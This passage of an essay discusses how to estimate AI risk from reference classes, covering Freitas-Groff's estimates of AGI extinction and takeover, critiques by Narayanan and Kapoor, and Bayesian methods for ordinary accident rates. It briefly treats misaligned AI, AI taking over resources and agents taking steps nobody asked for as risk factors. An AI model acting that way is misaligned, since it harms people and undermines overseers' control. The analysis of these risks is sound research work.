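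Arguments about AI accidents often become an exchange of comparisons. A critic of the AI industry might cite leaded gasoline, a defender might reply that thousands of other chemicals were harmless, and the critic might answer that few of those reached a billion people. Each comparison is reasonable, and either side can always add another.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo makes a different complaint in his 2021 post *Taboo "Outside View"*. People now use "outside view" for many other methods, including extending a trend line, deferring to experts and lowering an estimate because it sounds strange. EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* also notes that people use the two terms for other contrasts. Kokotajlo worries that these methods gain prestige from studies of reference classes, which never tested them. The remedy is to name the method, so someone who says that the outside view makes AI disasters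 unlikely should say which past cases they have in mind and how many went wrong.

Neither objection is a reason to ignore past rates. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff, whose estimates for AI appear below, finds the tennis objection informative but not very damaging, because some classes are more plausible than others and the spread of their rates shows what range is reasonable. The spread also shows which comparison someone must rely on to get a very high or very low number. This seems right as long as people list their classes before they look at the rates, since the spread of classes chosen afterward would mainly reflect what they wanted to find.

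### Does AI extinction have a reference class?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that no class of past events can tell us the probability that AI will wipe out humanity. Their argument has five main steps:

1. A government that restricts people's freedom because of a risk must be able to justify its estimate of that risk to people who doubt it.
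2. There are only three ways to do so: from past cases, from a theory of how the event would happen, or from the judgment of a forecaster.
3. Past cases are a good guide only if the process behind them resembles the process behind the new event. Nothing in the past resembles losing control of an AI more capable than people.
4. No theory fills the gap. Physics lets astronomers estimate the risk from large asteroids by studying small ones, but AI risk depends on technical progress and on how people govern it.
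5. Forecasters' judgments vary too much, and nobody can check them.

They conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on these probabilities, and should prefer measures that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

The fifth step has the most evidence behind it. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecaster with a strong record put it at 0.38%. We can't tell from those records who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never forecasts below 1%. To show reliably that the second is worse, we would need about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. A person could therefore exaggerate tiny risks for a whole career and still have an excellent record. Narayanan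 and Kapoor also suspect that people who already worry about AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting, which would be a selection effect.

The third step is more open to dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that the lack of a reference class is "a matter of degree, not kind", since no event has a single correct one. Their scale runs from coin tosses through car accidents to political upheavals, with AI extinction beyond the far end. But a poor match seems to justify giving a very wide range rather than none. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, agree that nobody can calculate a frequency of human extinction, because it has never happened. But they point out that policymakers sometimes need only a bound or a ranking, and that a range with a high upper end can be a reason to pay more attention to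 a risk.

Another reply is to split the event into steps that do have precedents, and multiply their probabilities. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes how researchers have done this for nuclear war and for pandemics that start in a laboratory. But two teams that used the same simple model to estimate the risk from experiments on flu viruses got answers that differed by a factor of more than ten million. Splitting up the problem doesn't resolve disagreements, though it makes it easier to see where they are.

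A reader of the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary, or that it would probably increase the risk, and they assert both. They partly answer this in a footnote, which puts the burden of proof on people who want to restrict freedom. This is a political view, so someone who thinks the burden should fall on whoever creates the danger can accept all their points about evidence and reach the opposite conclusion.

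The argument is much weaker against estimates of ordinary accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor give car insurance as an example of a class that works, because an insurer's choice of past drivers might change the estimate by only 20% or so. Ordinary AI accidents fall between car accidents and political upheavals on their scale. They have happened many times and will happen again, and anyone who counts them will be able to tell within a year or two if a forecast was wrong. Waymo's crash rate is as well grounded as most insurance figures. A new kind of product, such as a household robot that runs on a new model, has no record in its first months, so the objection is stronger there. But we can start with a rough rate from older products and replace it as the robots' own record grows, which we can't do for extinction.

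### An attempt to estimate extinction from past classes

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) uses dozens of past rates from several reference classes to estimate the chance that superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI) would cause human extinction. It is the fullest attempt to do what Narayanan and Kapoor consider impossible. The table shows the figures for the first 50 years of such AGI.

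| Class | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species that died out after a more capable one appeared | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that might have seemed to threaten extinction | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Products with a serious defect | 1 in 5 billion | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Current AI incidents, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0 | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Other proposed causes of extinction, such as asteroids | 0 | 0.06% | 0.005% |

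Freitas-Groff gave the most weight to the reference class of species, then to other proposed causes of extinction, and far less to the rest. The probability of extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how the classes are combined.

Most of this range comes from choices that the data can't settle. About half of large animal species died out after humans arrived. If AI is to us as humans were to mammoths, that suggests a rate of 50%. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, the others have never driven a species extinct. Averaging over all eight gives 6.25%, and averaging over about 450 species of primate gives 0.11%. Humans belong to all three classes, so this is another case of Alfred's problem.

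The inventions show how much depends on what counts as one case. No invention has wiped us out, so the estimate has to come from a starting assumption. Freitas-Groff used a standard one that is equivalent to having already seen one case, half of which was a catastrophe. After n inventions without an extinction, the estimated rate for the next is:

0.5 / (n + 1)

Grouping the threatening inventions into ten categories gives a risk estimate of 4.5% for the first ten years after an invention. Counting the roughly 90 inventions individually gives 0.5%. Freitas-Groff thinks both figures are probably too high because they leave out everything else we know, including how long humans have survived.

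The combined estimate also depends on the type of average. The ordinary weighted average across the classes is about 3.8%, more than a hundred times the geometric mean of the same figures, which is about 0.03%. The geometric mean is much less sensitive to the largest values. For example, the ordinary average of 10% and one in a million is about 5%, while their geometric mean is about 0.03%. People who combine forecasts disagree about which is better.

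Freitas-Groff calls the work rough and invites readers to change the weights, but it supports two modest conclusions. Past classes give no reason to dismiss extinction as absurdly unlikely, and the only class that supports a probability above one half treats AI as the equal of early humans. Freitas-Groff also estimated the share of resources now available to people that AI might come to control. That range was higher, 5% to 60%, because new species, governments and companies have often taken over resources without wiping anyone out.

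### Ordinary accidents need their own estimate

In Freitas-Groff's work, product defects come closest to ordinary accidents. Carmakers recalled 58.5% of American car models within 50 years of production, but only 8.2% for a defect that could kill. A car owner's chance of being killed by a defective part was about one in 27 million, though that figure relies on a guess about how deadly such defects are.

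Freitas-Groff considers these rates nearly useless for predicting extinction, since a faulty airbag has little in common with a faulty superintelligence. They are rather good for predicting ordinary accidents. The 8.2% is roughly the share of widely sold, well-regulated machines that turn out to have a potentially deadly flaw. It doesn't measure how many people the flaws injured. It also depends on public attitudes, because a society that cares more about safety will order more recalls.

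We can't extrapolate from one kind of estimate to the other. Freitas-Groff tried, using deaths recorded in the AI Incident Database to estimate the chance that a severe incident would kill all 8 billion people. With a normal distribution, the estimate was zero. With a power law, it was between five in a billion and 13 in a million. None of the distributions passed a test of fit, and there were too few deadly incidents to fit one properly. We can learn very little about the largest accidents from small ones, especially if harm is heavy-tailed.

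Ordinary accidents and extinction also have different causes. Most ordinary accidents are mistakes, while the usual extinction scenario involves misalignment. Better error checking could halve the number of mistakes and do nothing about misalignment. A single figure for "AI risk" would hide this difference, and would let people use a low accident rate to dismiss the danger of extinction, or use fear of extinction to argue that hospital software is unsafe.

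### The three classes side by side

For ordinary accidents, medicine, social programs and chemicals provide these rates:

| Class and unit | What counts as harm | Rate | Main selection effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved drugs | Withdrawal from the market | 1.35% to 4.2% | Leaves out drugs that developers dropped during testing, so too low for all attempted treatments |
| Approved drugs | Withdrawal, boxed warning or safety communication | 32% | Regulators find more where they look harder, so could be too low |
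| Hospital stays | Any injury from care | 23.6% | Misses injuries that staff never wrote down, so probably too low |
| Studies of crime prevention programs | Significantly more crime | 3.8% | Few programs get tested, so could be too high or too low |
| Chemicals in use in the US | A restriction rule made, pending or required | 0.05% | Nobody has examined most of them, so too low |
| Chemicals tested because of wide use | Cancer in at least one group of rats or mice | about 20% | Leaves out widely used chemicals that were also under suspicion, so somewhat too low |
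| All chemicals in the same tests | Cancer in at least one group of rats or mice | 52% | Testers chose most of them on suspicion, so too high |

The definition of harm can change the rate more than the choice of reference class does. A broader definition raises the American drug rate 24-fold, and a stricter one cuts the rate from the rodent tests from 52% to about 1%.

When the definition of harm is kept roughly the same, rates differ between classes about fourfold under a strict definition and twofold under a broad one. The strict definition counts only things that a regulator or evaluator judged harmful overall, and gives rates of 4.2% for Canadian drugs, 3.8% for the crime studies and about 1% for chemicals registered in the EU. The broad definition counts any important hazard that came to light, and gives rates of 32% for American drugs, 20% for widely used chemicals in the rodent tests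 and 15% for the high-volume substances that the EU's chemicals agency screened.

This comparison somewhat favors the argument, because the definitions match only loosely and it leaves out the American restriction rate of 0.05%. Including that rate would widen the range under the strict definition to a factor of 84, but the rate mostly reflects how few chemicals regulators have examined. It helps to settle what counts as an accident before arguing about whether AI is more like a drug or a pesticide, since two people who estimate the risk at 3% and 30% may only be using different definitions.

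### Adding AI's own record

A borrowed rate is only a starting point, and Bayesian statistics provides a way to update it. Analysts choose a starting rate r, called a prior, and decide how many AI cases it is worth, m. They then observe n AI deployments, x of which have an accident. The updated estimate is:

(m × r + x) / (m + n)

A prior worth m cases adds m imaginary cases to the real ones. Suppose two analysts agree on what counts as an accident, but one starts from 4.2%, the Canadian withdrawal rate, and the other from 32%, the American rate of safety events. If each treats the prior as worth 50 cases, they begin with 2.1 and 16 imaginary accidents, respectively.

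| AI's own record | Estimate starting from 4.2% | Estimate starting from 32% |
|---|---|---|
| No data | 4.2% | 32% |
| 1 accident in 20 deployments | 4.4% | 24% |
| 10 accidents in 200 | 4.8% | 10.4% |
| 100 accidents in 2,000 | 5.0% | 5.7% |

With 20 deployments, the analysts' estimates still differ more than fivefold and depend more on the choice of reference class than on the data, but with 2,000 they nearly agree. The choice of class therefore matters most for new products, and collecting more data makes it matter less.

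The figure of 50 is a judgment about relevance. Lexchin's sample had 528 drugs, but a drug is not an AI deployment, so using 50 counts about ten drugs as one deployment. If the priors counted as only five cases each, one accident in 20 deployments would bring the estimates to 4.8% and 10.4%. If they counted as 500, the same record would hardly move the estimates, which would be 4.2% and 31%.

A single analyst who can't decide between the two priors can keep both and update their weights from the data. One accident in 20 deployments is about 29 times as likely under the lower prior as under the higher one. If the two began with equal weight, the lower one now has about 97% of the weight, and the combined estimate is 5.1%. This is a much better way to choose a class than arguing back and forth over which one applies, because a class loses weight when it predicts badly.

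All of this depends on the analysts choosing the deployments before knowing how they turned out. Twenty hospitals that run the same model may count as little more than one case, since a shared flaw would affect them all. The analysts also need to use one definition of harm throughout. The 32% figure covers safety events, so using it as a prior for serious injuries would be a mistake that only a lot of data could correct.

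### Learning from several classes at once

AI products also differ from one another. We could estimate a separate rate for each type, which leaves very little data for some of them, or pool them all, which hides real differences. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each type's estimated rate toward the average for all types, and moves it further when the type has less data.

In this invented example, the average for all types is 4%, and it counts as much as 50 cases:

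| Type of product | Accidents | Raw rate | After partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors | 0 in 10 | 0% | 3.3% |
| Hospital triage tools | 4 in 40 | 10% | 6.7% |
| Coding agents | 12 in 600 | 2% | 2.2% |

The tutors' accident-free record is too short to be strong evidence, so their estimate ends up close to the average. The coding agents have so much data that their estimate stays close to their own observed accident rate.

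Here the strength of the pull doesn't have to be a guess, because it can come from how much the types differ. If their true rates have an average of μ and a standard deviation of σ, a common choice is:

m = μ(1 − μ)/σ² − 1

With an average of 4% and a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points, m is about 52. If the standard deviation is 10 points, m is about 3, and each type has to be judged almost entirely on its own record.

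We could also pool AI with drugs, social programs and chemicals, but three older classes are too few to show how much such classes usually vary. Pooling also assumes that, before seeing the data, we have no reason to expect AI to be more unusual than the others. People who think AI is unlike any earlier technology reject that assumption, and pooling can't settle whether they are right.

### Checking the recording ratio

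More data doesn't fix a skewed record of AI accidents, and only makes people more confident in the wrong answer. An analyst should therefore correct for selection before updating a prior, and since nobody knows the recording ratio, should try several values. If a record has 200 deployments and ten accidents, dividing the observed odds by the ratio gives:

| Harmful cases are this many times as likely to be recorded | Implied accident rate |
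|---|---|
| 0.2 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 0.05% |

The ratio could realistically be below 1 if companies keep quiet about failures or users don't notice them, or 100 if the record comes from the news.

The correction carries over to the Bayesian estimates. With a ratio of 5, the record amounts to about two accidents in 200 deployments instead of ten, and the two analysts would get about 1.7% and 7.2% instead of 4.8% and 10.4%. (Even these are too precise, because a corrected record contains less information than a real cohort of 200.)

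It often helps to work backward from a decision. Suppose a regulator would require independent testing for any type of product with an accident rate above 2%. In this example, the rate stays above 2% unless harmful deployments are at least 2.6 times as likely to be recorded as harmless ones, so the regulator only needs to know whether the ratio is above or below 2.6. If the accidents came from newspapers, the ratio is almost certainly above 2.6, and the record doesn't justify the rule. If they came from a register of every deployment, the ratio is probably lower, and could be below 1 if some accidents went unnoticed.

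### Adjusting for what is different about AI

The last step is to decide whether AI is more or less likely to go wrong than the class that supplied the rate, which is the factor k from earlier. These features of AI seem the most important:

| Feature of AI | Adjustment | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Most products face no independent trials before release | Up, compared with drugs | How often accidents happen |
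| Agents can take steps that nobody asked for | Up | How often accidents happen, and how bad they are |
| People use general-purpose products for tasks that nobody tested | Up | How often accidents happen |
| Copies of a model share its flaws | Up | How bad the worst accidents are |
| Developers can correct or withdraw a model that runs on their own servers within hours | Down, compared with drugs and chemicals | How long an accident lasts |
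| Companies can log use and run very large experiments | Down, for harms that show up quickly | How long a flaw goes unnoticed |
| Developers can release a product to a few users first | Down | How many people a flaw reaches |
| New versions replace old ones every few months | Either way | How long any evidence stays relevant |
| Models are becoming more capable | Either way | Both the number of errors and the difficulty of the tasks people hand over |

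Several of these features change the severity of accidents more than their number, so adjusting the accident rate for them would be a mistake. An analyst who raised the rate because copies share flaws, and then allowed for worse accidents for the same reason, would count that feature twice.

Multiplying a rate by k works only when the rate is low. If k is 4, a rate of 32% becomes 128%, which is impossible. Multiplying the odds is safer, and turns 32% into 65%. Freitas-Groff likewise suggests starting from a reference class and then asking what odds ratio each further argument supports.

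People will disagree about k, but they can show how much it changes the estimate. If the starting rate is 4.2% and we multiply its odds by k, a k of 0.5 gives 2.1% and a k of 5 gives 18%. This roughly eightfold range is wider than the fourfold gap between the three classes under the strict definition. Someone who chooses carefully between drugs and chemicals but assumes without comment that k is 1 has therefore overlooked the larger source of uncertainty.

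Analysts should make these adjustments before they add AI's own record to the calculation. Accidents in real deployments already reflect the lack of trials, the quick corrections and everything else in the table, so adjusting the final estimate would count these factors twice.
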